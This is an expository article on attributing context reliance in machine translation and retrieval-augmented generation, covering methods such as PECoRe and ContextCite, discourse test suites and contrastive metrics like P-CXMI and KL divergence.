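# Attributing context reliance in machine translation and retrieval-augmented generation

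## What it means for an output to depend on context

A translation model may receive earlier sentences of a document along with the one it has to translate, and a question-answering model may receive passages found by a search engine along with the question. Researchers call this extra text the context. Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a model's output depend on the context, and which parts of the context they depend on.

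Suppose an English story mentions two sisters and continues, "Are they at the hotel?" French has no neutral "they", so the translation needs either *elles*, for a group of women, or *ils*, for men or a mixed group. Only the earlier mention of the sisters shows that *elles* is correct. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar hotel sentence to explain its method. The model produces "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" when given the preceding text and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" without it.

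The other case comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step places passages in the model's prompt before the model answers. A programmer asks whether the method `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data. The search step finds a documentation page that confirms it does, and the model answers yes and cites the page. The answer may depend on that page, as *elles* depends on its context, but the model could also have produced it from parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights during training. The agreement between the page and the answer doesn't show whether the page had any part in producing it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) uses a pandas example of this kind.

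### How context enters a prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding procedure picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random from the distribution, adds it to the output, and the process repeats. Each new token therefore depends on both the input and the tokens already produced, which are called the generation prefix.

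Let $x$ be the current sentence or question, $C$ the context and $y_{<i}$ the prefix at step $i$. The model computes $P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}, C)$ with context and $P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ without it. Comparing the two isolates the effect of $C$ only if everything else, including the prefix, stays the same. In the hotel example, one translation starts with "Sont" and the other with "Ils", so the prefixes differ after the first word. Forced decoding makes the distributions comparable by keeping the prefix the same. The model runs without context, but instead of choosing its own tokens, it scores the translation it produced with context, one token at a time. After the shared prefix "Sont-", *ils* is more likely than *elles* without context and less likely with it.

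Where the context goes depends on the type of model. In encoder-decoder models, which many translation systems use, the encoder turns the whole input into numerical representations, and the decoder generates the output from those representations and its own prefix. Earlier English sentences can go into the encoder before the current one, followed by a separator. Their French translations can also go into the decoder, at the start of the output. Sarti and colleagues trained models both ways, with up to four preceding sentences. In a model with context on both sides, *elles* might depend on the English word "sisters" or on the French *sœurs* that the model generated earlier.

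Decoder-only models, the usual design for chat assistants, have no separate encoder. The passages, question and answer form one sequence, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) writes this sequence as context tokens, then query tokens, then the response so far. To find out what a passage contributed, one can delete its tokens and recompute the probability of the same response.

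A token is context-sensitive if the model's next-token distribution changes markedly when the context is removed. This can be true even if the token would have been the most likely choice without the context. A correct token may also not depend on the context. Sarti and colleagues tested their models on 250 subtitle translations with ambiguous pronouns. The largest bilingual model chose the right pronoun in 83% of the translations, but it needed the context to do so in only 58% of the translations. In the other 25%, it was right without the context. A model can be right without context by defaulting to the masculine, which is correct whenever the referent is masculine.

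### Which tokens, and which parts of the context

Attributing context reliance means finding which generated tokens depended on the context, and which words or spans of the context each of those tokens depended on. Such a word or span is called a contextual cue. In the hotel example, the context-dependent token is *elles* and its cue is "sisters".

A mistranslation that Sarti and colleagues found in text from Wikipedia shows why it is useful to ask both which output tokens depend on context and which context tokens they depend on. One sentence describes how a mob of market women forced the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next begins, "In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris". "They" are the king and Madam Elizabeth, a man and a woman, so French requires the masculine *ils*. The model used *ils* when it translated the sentence alone, but switched to the feminine *elles*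 when it also had the previous sentence. Someone who asked only which tokens depended on context would find *elles* and might count it as a success for a context-aware system. But *elles* depended on "mob of market women", so the model had attached the pronoun to the wrong people.

Earlier research mostly examined either which parts of the context inform a translation model or which parts of the output the context had changed. According to Sarti and colleagues, studies of the first kind found that supposedly context-aware models often failed to use the context or attended to irrelevant words, while studies of the second kind aimed to detect gender bias or content that a translation had added or dropped.

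The split arose partly because researchers had evaluated explanation methods largely on classifiers, which make a single prediction per input, so they didn't have to choose which prediction to explain. When they applied the same methods to text generation, they kept things simple by fixing one position in advance. For example, a model given "The pictures of the cat" should continue with "are", and the experimenter checks whether the explanation attributes that verb to "pictures".

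That works, but only for dependences that somebody has already thought of. In a sports report, one of Sarti and colleagues' models translated the score "26-00" as "26:00", and they traced the colon to a kick-off time of 10:00 in the previous sentence. It is hard to imagine anyone building a test set for that error. Their framework, PECoRe, therefore joins the two questions in one pipeline, which looks for context-sensitive tokens in the model's output and then searches for the cues behind each. Joining them also gives the search for cues a specific choice to explain, such as why the model generated *elles* instead of *ils*. The drawback is that if the first step misses a context-sensitive token, the pipeline never searches for its cue.

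### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards for judging explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. For context attribution, plausibility means agreement with the cues that human annotators mark as relevant, and faithfulness means agreement with what influenced the output.

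To show how much the two can differ, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a deliberately dishonest tool. It displays a heat map over the input text, supposedly showing which words mattered to the model. The tool highlights random content words when the model's prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the tool make better decisions because they trust the predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction.

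The reverse mismatch is also possible. After "A report about the Impressionists", the verb should be "has" because the subject, "report", is singular. Sarti and colleagues note that a model might instead rely on the article "A", since a singular noun has to follow it. An attribution that highlighted "A" would then be faithful but score badly against the annotators' labels.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness. If people could tell how the model had reached its output, they wouldn't need the explanation. Annotators also mark the words that should have mattered, which is little help when the model makes a mistake. No careful annotator would mark "mob of market women" as the cue for "they", for example. A low plausibility score may therefore mean that the attribution method failed, or that it correctly identified the wrong words the model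 relied on.

The common substitute is to erase the parts of the input that an attribution ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Such tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse. Retrieved passages can easily violate this assumption. If two passages state the same fact, erasing only one may not change the prediction, even though the model relied on that fact.

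They also object to yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. An explanation always simplifies the model, so the two will diverge on some input, and a determined critic can find it. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such measurements, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

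### Contributing to an answer and corroborating it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attributions, which identify sources that support the output, from contributive attributions, which identify sources that influenced it.

Corroboration is a relation between two texts, a source and a statement. The source may contain the statement word for word, paraphrase it, or imply it. A human reader can judge whether it does, and so can an entailment model (a classifier that decides whether one text implies another), though less reliably. The same source would corroborate the statement even if a different model had produced it.

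Contribution is always relative to a particular model's output, and Worledge and colleagues define it by a counterfactual. Their main definition covers only training data and concerns how things would differ if the model had trained without a given source. An appendix sketches the version that matters for context, which concerns what the output would have been without the source in the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues build on this idea of contribution and score each source in the context, usually a sentence, by its importance to the response. They check the scores by removing the top-ranked sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original response falls.

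Whether an output differs when a source is removed depends on whether one compares wording or meaning. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changes the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same in different words. If the answer becomes "At least 3,000 kilometers", it has lost information. Their proposed test compares meanings, so the source counts as contributive only in the second case. Methods that compare token probabilities, such as those of Sarti and colleagues and Cohen-Wang and colleagues, can also detect a source that affected only the phrasing.

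When a model misreads its source, the source contributes to the model's statement without corroborating it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this case to argue for studying contribution. For example, if a passage gives a company's revenue and the model reports the figure as profit, nothing in the context supports the statement, so a corroborative method may return no source. A contributive method should return the sentence about revenue, which a person needs to find the mistake.

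The pandas question is the reverse. The documentation supports the answer, but if the model would have answered yes anyway, removing the page barely changes the probability and the page gets a low score. By the removal definition that score is correct, because the page made little difference. Trinh and colleagues reply that readers can't tell from such a score whether a passage is irrelevant or the model already knew its content. They want to separate the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it carries, and to credit a passage that supports a correct answer even when the model's weights hold the same fact. Much of this disagreement is about what "contribute" should mean. A removal score is usable as long as nobody takes a low one as proof that the passage was irrelevant.

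Faithfulness applies to claims about what contributed to an answer. A corroborative citation can be correct or incorrect, but it can be faithful or unfaithful only when someone reads it as such a claim.

### From translation to citations

Machine translation was a sensible place to begin because the source sentence limits what a correct output can be, which makes automatic scoring easier, and because datasets already existed in which annotators had marked the context that resolves an ambiguity. Sarti and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that the approach could help produce trustworthy citations in RAG. A year later, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) adapted it for that purpose under the name MIRAGE in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. An ambiguous pronoun has only a few possible translations, but in RAG an answer to an open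 question can take many forms. The contexts are also longer, and readers want to know which document a sentence came from, so findings about single tokens have to be combined into a citation.

A supporting passage is enough to check an answer, but it does not establish where the answer came from. As Qi and colleagues point out, a passage can imply an answer, or closely resemble it, without having influenced it, because the model may have relied on memorised knowledge. If the model then cites a passage that happens to agree, the citation is a post-rationalisation, and the answer is correct but does not depend on the passage.

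Answering from memory becomes a problem when the retrieved documents disagree with what the model remembers. For example, version 2 of pandas removed `df.append()`. A model that answered the question about version 1 from memory may give the same confident yes to someone whose retrieved documentation covers version 2. Its citations for version 1 were all well supported, so checking them would not have revealed this risk. It is easy to miss because some work on RAG uses "answer faithfulness" to mean support by the retrieved documents. Sarti and colleagues avoid the word "faithfulness" for their own method because researchers use it in too many ways.

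Knowing what a model used can also help verify its statements. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that contributed to it do not also support it. They found that giving a language model the sentences that had contributed to its statement could greatly improve how well it verified that statement. Their method also located text that an attacker had planted in the context to control the response.

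## Translation problems that need context, and the tests built on them

To check whether an attribution method finds the right tokens and cues, researchers need sentences that a model can't translate reliably without context. Such sentences are uncommon. In *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) used a model that handles one sentence at a time to translate 2,000 pairs of consecutive English subtitles into Russian. Annotators judged each translation by itself and then whether the two fitted together. They accepted 82% of the pairs and found at least one bad translation in another 11%. In the remaining 7%, both translations were good individually but wrong together. This count is conservative, because the annotators rejected a pair only if no other interpretation or further context could have justified it.

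### Where a sentence alone is not enough

Pronouns are the best-studied case. Anaphora is the use of a word, usually a pronoun, to refer back to something already mentioned, called the antecedent. *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "Oh, I hate flies. Look, there's another one!" followed by "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you." If the French translation of the first line uses *mouches*, which is feminine, "it" must be translated as *la*. If it uses *moucherons*, a masculine word for small flies, "it" must be *le*. The English is the same in both cases, so the correct pronoun depends on how the first line was translated. The problem also arises when translating from French, because *elle* can mean "she" or "it".

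Lexical choice is the problem of picking the right sense of an ambiguous word. In another example from Bawden and colleagues, someone says, "It's a little steeper than I was expecting." After an offer of £50, "steeper" means more expensive and the French is *cher*. After a question about how someone's feet are holding up, it describes a slope and the French is *raide*.

Lexical cohesion requires a document to stick to one translation of a word, even when several would be acceptable. French has at least two everyday words for "crazy", *dingue* and *fou*. If a character asks "What's crazy about me?" and then "Is this crazy?", the translation of the second line should repeat whichever word the first one used. Names need the same consistency, but the model that Voita and colleagues studied translated "Julia" as Dzhuliya in one Russian sentence and Yuliya in the next.

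Ellipsis is the omission of words that the listener can fill in. English allows "You saw what happened. We all did", but Russian has no equivalent of this "did", so the translator has to supply the verb "saw". The model supplied *khoteli*, which made the sentence mean "we all wanted to". A missing verb can also leave a noun without a clear grammatical role. In "Have you been to her home? Her work?", the Russian for "her work" needs the case ending that goes with "been to", but the model gave it the ending of a subject.

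Deixis covers words whose reference depends on who is speaking, to whom and where, such as "I", "you" and "here". It causes difficulty mainly because many languages have a familiar and a polite "you", like French *tu* and *vous*. In one of the Russian examples, the model used the polite form for "since your return" and the familiar form for "Tell me" in the next sentence, though both were addressed to the same person. Either form would have been fine if used in both sentences. Russian past-tense verbs also show the speaker's gender, and the model used feminine forms for one speaker in one sentence and masculine forms in the next.

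Deixis accounted for 37% of the mismatches that Voita and colleagues found, ellipsis for 29% and lexical cohesion for 14%. Anaphora, which they counted separately from other deixis, accounted for 6%. These shares describe Russian subtitles and would differ for other languages and kinds of text, but they suggest that a model can do well on pronoun tests and still leave most context problems unsolved.

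### How the test suites work

Researchers usually score a translation system by comparing its output with a human reference translation. BLEU, the best-known score, measures how many short word sequences the two share. Since context affects few words, getting them right barely changes a BLEU score. Voita and colleagues built a context-aware system that scored 32.38 on BLEU, against 32.40 for the system without context. On a test of consistent politeness, the context-aware system scored 81.6% and the other 50%. Researchers therefore build test suites that contain only the difficult cases.

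| Suite | Translation direction | Size | Construction | Score without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscEvalMT | English to French | 200 pronoun items and 200 word-choice items, two candidates each | Hand-written | 50% by design |
| ContraPro | English to German | 12,000 pronoun items, three candidates each | Automatic extraction from subtitles | 33% for guessing; 44% and 47% for two sentence-level models |
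| Voita and colleagues' suite | English to Russian | 3,000 politeness items, 2,000 name items, 1,000 ellipsis items | Partly automatic, with human checking | 50% by design for politeness; for one sentence-level model, 46% on names, 53% on noun endings and 28% on missing verbs |
| MuDA | English to 14 languages | A tagger for any corpus; 3,385 test sentences from TED talks per language | Rules applied to reference translations | No fixed level |
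| CTXPRO | English to and from seven languages | A tagger for any corpus; 4,414 to 10.1 million subtitle examples per phenomenon and language | Rules applied to both languages | No fixed level |

DiscEvalMT, a test suite by Bawden and colleagues, is small but tightly controlled. Its pronoun items come in blocks of four, like the one about flies. The English is the same in all four items, but the French antecedent is masculine in two and feminine in the other two. A model that ignores context ranks *la* and *le* the same way every time, so it gets exactly two of the four right. In half of the items the antecedent is deliberately mistranslated, for example with "spiders" or "butterflies" in place of "flies". The pronoun should still agree with the French word, which tests whether a model uses the French context. The word-choice items, which mix lexical choice and cohesion, work the same way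 in blocks of two.

Two hundred items are too few to separate systems of similar quality. In *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) therefore extracted ContraPro automatically from film subtitles. They searched for an English "it" matched to a German *er*, *sie* or *es* (masculine, feminine and neuter), used software to find the antecedent, and discarded doubtful cases. They kept 4,000 items for each pronoun and made two wrong versions of each item by swapping the pronoun. The antecedent is one sentence back in 7,075 items and in the same sentence as the pronoun in 2,400. Those 2,400 items need no context from other sentences, which partly explains why sentence-level models beat guessing.

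For the politeness part of their Russian suite, Voita and colleagues took passages with a consistent form of "you" and prepared a fully familiar and a fully polite version of each. They made a wrong variant of each version by switching the form in its last sentence. As in DiscEvalMT, this symmetry limits a context-free model to 50%. The ellipsis items have no such symmetry, so finding their baseline requires running a model.

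MuDA and CTXPRO are tools that find context-dependent words in any collection of translated documents. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), which introduced MuDA, looked for words that became much more probable when a model had context (a measure called P-CXMI) and sorted them into types, rather than starting from a list of known problems. This turned up a problem that earlier test suites had missed, the choice of verb form. English "made", for example, can correspond to several Spanish past tenses, depending on the surrounding text. MuDA tags each type using rules. The cohesion rule, for instance, tags a word if the document has already paired it with the same English word at least three times. Native speakers of eight languages checked samples of the tags and found at least 88% of them correct for every type except ellipsis, where the figure ranged from 26% for Korean to 78%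 for Chinese.

*Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (Wicks and Post, 2023) describes CTXPRO, which looks for up to four linked words. When "it" is translated as German *sie*, these are the two pronouns, the English antecedent and its German translation, which must be a feminine singular noun. For ellipsis, the rules exclude direct translations. French *faire* for "do" doesn't count, but *savoir* ("to know") does, because it implies that "know" appeared earlier, as in "I just figured you need to know. And now you do." The politeness examples are less reliable because Wicks and Post found no consistent cue to search for, so CTXPRO collects every "you" without checking that the context determines its form. Politeness examples make up most of its data, while examples that require a specific antecedent are under 1% of the subtitles in every language.

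Software identified the antecedents in ContraPro and CTXPRO, whereas human annotators marked the cues in SCAT, a set of English–French subtitles.

### Ranking translations and producing them

DiscEvalMT, ContraPro and the Russian suite are contrastive tests. The model scores the correct translation and the incorrect ones by forced decoding, without generating a translation of its own, and passes an item if it gives the correct one the highest probability. This is quick and automatic, and it avoids disputes over acceptable paraphrases because the candidates differ only in the word under test.

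This comparison has a weakness, because users see only the translation the model generates. Suppose a model has to translate "It is making honey" after a sentence about a bee, which is feminine in French (*abeille*). It gives "Elle fait du miel" a probability of 10% and "Il fait du miel" 8%, so it passes the test. But if it gives "Il produit du miel" 15%, it will most likely produce that translation, with the wrong pronoun. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (2016), which used the same method to study grammatical errors, includes a case of the reverse, where the model preferred the wrong candidate but then translated the sentence correctly.

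The inputs also differ. As Müller and colleagues note, the model receives the human translation of the preceding sentences during ranking, but in real translation it has to rely on its own, including any errors. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, found that contrastive tests can give false positives, and they recommend building the candidates from machine output, which is closer to what a model would write.

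*Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) reports that many document-level models did extremely well on the contrastive suites but couldn't produce the correct pronoun when they translated. The paper converts the suites into generation tests, in which an output passes if it contains the correct word or phrase and none of the incorrect ones.

The rule also makes mistakes, as the paper acknowledges. French *la* means "the" as well as "it", so a model that wrote "I'll kill the fly" (*la mouche*) would pass the item about flies without producing a pronoun. One that wrote "I'll take care of it" (*je m'en occupe*) would fail with a good translation. MuDA similarly penalizes correct synonyms, because it scores how well a system's words match the tagged words of the reference. CTXPRO also uses the sentences as they are, without adding wrong variants. In *Recovering document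 annotations for sentence-level bitext* (2024), systems receive up to ten preceding sentences, and CTXPRO's software computes the systems' accuracy on gender, politeness and ellipsis.

The 50% baseline of DiscEvalMT doesn't apply when a model generates its own translation, because the translation may contain neither candidate. Sarti and colleagues checked whether their models' translations contained the expected word. The smaller of their two bilingual models produced it in 40% of the pronoun items before they trained the model to use context and in 60% afterwards. For word choice, the figures were 29% and 36%.

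### Correct words without context

A context-free model can look competent if an evaluation reports only the pronouns the model favours by default. The context-free model of Bawden and colleagues got 80% of the masculine French pronouns in DiscEvalMT right and 20% of the feminine ones, for an average of 50%. On ContraPro, a context-free model of Müller and colleagues scored 85% on *es*, 31% on *sie* and 17% on *er*. The training data explains this pattern, since "it" corresponded to *es* about four times as often as to *sie* and nearly six times as often as to *er*.

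The same default produced an odd result elsewhere in ContraPro. The context-free model got 38% of pronouns right when the antecedent was one sentence back, but 67% when it was more than three sentences back. The model had no context in either case, and it scored higher on the most distant items because three quarters of them happened to need *es*.

A model can choose the right word without using context. One that always translates "steeper" as *cher* will be right whenever people are discussing prices. DiscEvalMT controls for this by pairing every such sentence with one where *raide* is correct. The natural documents that MuDA and CTXPRO draw on have no such pairing, so a model that always picks the most frequent sense is right as often as that sense occurs. A model can also be consistent by accident. Voita and colleagues found that their sentence-level system repeated words more than human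 translators did, perhaps because the search for a probable translation favours common words.

A model that uses context may not use the part an annotator would expect. One ContraPro passage runs "What's with the door?", "It won't open", "Is it locked?" The German for "door", *Tür*, is feminine, so the last "it" should be *sie*. If the model gets only one sentence of context, its input doesn't include "door", but it can copy the *sie* from the German for "It won't open", using that pronoun as its cue instead of the noun.

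For these reasons, a suite score is best compared with the same model's score without context. Sarti and colleagues' small model got 60% of the pronoun items right but needed the context in only 24%. Tests that remove or scramble the context apply this comparison more widely.

### Where large language models stand

Large language models have outperformed every earlier system on DiscEvalMT. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) tested twelve models. They showed each model both candidates and asked which was correct, rather than comparing probabilities, then repeated the question with the order reversed. They used half of the items to develop their prompts and the other half for testing.

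The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt to reason step by step. It chose correctly in 97% of the pronoun items and 96% of the word-choice items in the test half. In 2017, the best system of Bawden and colleagues reached 72.5% on pronouns and 57% on word choice. The strongest earlier result that Ataee and colleagues list, from 2022, was 83% and 68%.

The 97% probably overstates GPT-4o's ability a little. The model scored 88% on pronouns in the development half, and all five language models with published scores for both halves did better on the test half, which suggests that the test items are easier. GPT-4o's average across the two halves is about 92%. The reasoning prompt also told the model to look in the first sentence for what the ambiguous word refers to, which an ordinary translation request doesn't do. The prompt didn't help every model. GPT-4's pronoun score fell from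 94% to 88% when it had to reason, and Llama 3.2, a small open model, chose answers almost entirely by their position and scored 50%. Some of the models may also have been trained on DiscEvalMT's sentences, since the test has been public for years.

It is less clear how often these models produce the right word when they translate the sentences themselves. Ataee and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU and other whole-sentence measures, including COMET, a model trained to predict human quality ratings. On the pronoun items, GPT-4 scored 0.92 on COMET. NLLB-200, an older and much smaller translation model, wasn't far behind at 0.87, yet its translations were closer to the correct candidate than to the incorrect one in only about two thirds of the items, so a model can score well on COMET and still get many pronouns wrong.

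Language models also do better in broader comparisons. *Beyond the Sentence*, a 2025 survey by Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did better at document-level translation than Google Translate, DeepL and Tencent's system. The twelve models that Ataee and colleagues tested all date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The newer models would probably score close to the maximum on DiscEvalMT's ranking task, so the suite would be of little use for telling them apart. They should find ContraPro's distant antecedents and the longer documents that MuDA can tag harder, particularly if they are tested on the translations they produce.

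## Finding which generated tokens depend on context

Test suites such as ContraPro cover words that their designers already knew would need context. Finding context-sensitive tokens in any other translation or answer requires checking every token the model generated. PECoRe begins with this check, which Sarti and colleagues call context-sensitive token identification. It requires the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary at each step, but no human labels or reference translation.

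### How the search works

The model first generates an output with context, using any decoding procedure. It then scores the same output without the context by forced decoding, so every position has two next-token distributions. A contrastive metric turns each pair of distributions into a single number. A selector, usually a threshold, then marks tokens with high enough numbers as context-sensitive.

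Sarti and colleagues translated into French a news passage reporting that a politician named Martelly had sworn in a new Provisional Electoral Council (CEP). The next sentence is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." Without context, the model expanded the acronym to *Conseil Européen*, or European Council. With context, it correctly wrote *Conseil électoral provisoire*. The two translations are identical through *Conseil*, so the change from *Européen* to *électoral* is due to the context, and PECoRe flagged *électoral* as context-dependent.

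Sarti and colleagues adapted this procedure from contrastive conditioning, which Vamvas and Sennrich introduced in 2021 to check how translation systems handle ambiguous words. It reverses the contrastive test by keeping the translation fixed and comparing two versions of the source. If a system translates "Hand me that bow" as *Passe-moi cet arc*, one can score the French sentence once with "archery bow" in the source and once with "gift bow". If the archery version makes the translation more probable, the system has taken "bow" to mean the weapon. PECoRe makes the same comparison between a source with context and one without.

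The technique can also locate words that a translation added and source words that it left out, again without a reference. To do this, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, compared the likelihood of a whole sentence with that of its parts, given the corresponding sentence in the other language.

The fixed text in PECoRe is the model's own output. Using a human translation would be simpler, because annotators have already labeled it, but it would bring back the problem that Vamvas and Sennrich found in contrastive tests. Sarti and colleagues therefore used word-alignment software to transfer the human labels to the model's translation, though they concede that this sometimes misplaces them.

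The labels can also be incomplete. In one subtitle, "your chest" became *votre poitrine*, with the formal word for "your", because the earlier French lines had used the formal *vous*. PECoRe's metrics picked out *votre*, but the evaluation counted this as a mistake because the annotators had labelled only gendered pronouns.

### From a corpus score to a token score

One of the metrics, P-CXMI, began as a score for whole test sets. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, wanted to know how much a translation model used its context overall. Their measure, conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), is based on cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that a model gives to a set of reference translations. A lower cross-entropy means that the model finds the references less surprising. CXMI is the amount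 by which context lowers it:

$$\mathrm{CXMI}(C \to Y \mid X) = H_A(Y \mid X) - H_C(Y \mid X, C)$$

Here $X$ stands for the source sentences, $Y$ for their translations and $C$ for the context, while $H_A$ is the cross-entropy without context and $H_C$ the cross-entropy with it. For a test set of $N$ sentences, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{CXMI} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{q_C(y^{(n)} \mid x^{(n)}, C^{(n)})}{q_A(y^{(n)} \mid x^{(n)})}$$

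where $q_C$ and $q_A$ are the probabilities that the model gives to a translation with and without context. A positive value means that context made the references more probable on average, and a negative value means that it made them less probable.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* turned this into a score for single sentences and words. Leaving out the average gives one log ratio per sentence, called pointwise cross-mutual information, or P-CXMI. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the sentence score splits up exactly:

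$$\log \frac{q_C(y \mid x, C)}{q_A(y \mid x)} = \sum_i \log \frac{q_C(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, C)}{q_A(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}$$

Each term on the right is the P-CXMI of one token. The token scores add up to the sentence score, and CXMI is the average of the sentence scores, so a CXMI close to zero is hard to interpret. The context may have had no effect, it may have determined only a handful of pronouns among thousands of words, or its helpful and harmful effects may have cancelled out.

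Fernandes and colleagues compute both probabilities with a single model. They advise against using two models, one trained with context and one without, because a difference in architecture, training or even random seed could then be mistaken for an effect of context. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) compares systems of different designs, which raises a related problem. One design has more parameters than the others, which affects the probabilities it learns, so the paper relies mainly on the sign of CXMI and doesn't compare its size across models.

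A single model can serve both purposes only if it can translate without context. A model that always had context in training may behave oddly without it, and that would show up in a metric as context sensitivity. The usual remedy is to vary the amount of context during training. *When Does Translation Require Context?* trained its models with zero to three earlier sentences, and Sarti and colleagues varied the context in the same way.

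Removing the context takes information away from the model, but it also shortens the input. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* controls for this by also testing the model with randomly chosen context. It counts the model as using the correct context only if the random context gives different results. PECoRe has no such control, so a token could in theory get a high score because the model reacted to the presence of preceding text, regardless of its content.

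To validate CXMI, Fernandes and colleagues compared it with results on contrastive tests. For each test item, they recorded whether the model picked the right translation with context and the wrong one without it, and correlated this with the item's CXMI. The correlations were modest, at about 0.37 on ContraPro, 0.32 on the pronoun items of DiscEvalMT and 0.21 on its word-choice items. This may be partly because the test result depends on one word while an item's CXMI adds up the effects on every word in the sentence, which is a good argument for scoring tokens separately.

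### Comparing the two distributions

Suppose a model is translating the question about the two sisters at the hotel and has already written "Sont-". With context, it writes *elles*, which it gives a probability of 0.80. It gives *ils* 0.15 and all other tokens, treated here as a single token, 0.05. Without context, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05.

The likelihood ratio, which Sarti and colleagues take from Vamvas and Sennrich's 2021 work, divides the probability with context by the sum of the two probabilities:

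$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{ctx}}(y_i) + P_{\text{no-ctx}}(y_i)}$$

For *elles*, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80, and P-CXMI is the natural logarithm of 0.80 / 0.20, or 1.39. If the context makes a token $r$ times as probable, P-CXMI is $\log r$ and the likelihood ratio is $r/(1+r)$, so the two metrics always rank the tokens of a sentence in the same order. They can still lead to different selections, because the likelihood ratio compresses large effects. It is 0.80 for a token that becomes four times as probable and just under 1 for one that becomes four hundred times as probable.

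Sarti and colleagues print the formula for P-CXMI as $-\log(P_{\text{ctx}}/P_{\text{no-ctx}})$, which reverses the sign of the original. *Elles* would then score −1.39, and selecting high-scoring tokens would pick out those that the context had made less likely. This is probably a misprint, because they report that both P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio agreed well with human labels on sentences that needed context. That would hardly be possible if P-CXMI had ranked the tokens of every sentence in reverse order.

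Both metrics consider only the token that the model generated. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ctx}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{no-ctx}}) = \sum_{v \in V} P_{\text{ctx}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

The logarithm in this formula is the P-CXMI that token $v$ would have if the model generated it. KL divergence is therefore the average P-CXMI over all possible next tokens, weighted by each token's probability with context. In the example, *elles* contributes 0.80 × 1.39, *ils* contributes 0.15 × −1.61 and the other tokens contribute nothing, for a total of 0.87.

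Sarti and colleagues included KL divergence because context might affect more than the most likely token. If a word has a probability of 0.5 both with and without context, while one of its two competitors rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the other falls from 0.4 to 0.1, P-CXMI is zero but KL divergence is 0.42. KL divergence is therefore useful for finding places where context had any effect, but less useful for explaining why the model chose this word, since context didn't change the word's probability.

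KL divergence also doesn't show whether context made a token more or less likely. If a token has a probability of 0.95 without context and 0.60 with it, and a single competitor takes up the rest, the divergence is 0.56. A threshold may flag this token as context-sensitive, even though context shifted probability to the competitor. P-CXMI is −0.46 here, and the negative sign indicates that context made the token less likely.

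Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Sarti and colleagues did not test, is a more restrained relative of KL divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{ctx}} + P_{\text{no-ctx}})$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ctx}} \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{no-ctx}} \,\Vert\, M)$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. KL divergence depends on the order, has no upper limit, and grows quickly when a token is very unlikely without context. If *elles* had a probability of 0.001 without context instead of 0.20, and *ils* took up the difference, KL divergence would rise from 0.87 to 5.07, while Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise from 0.21 to 0.44.

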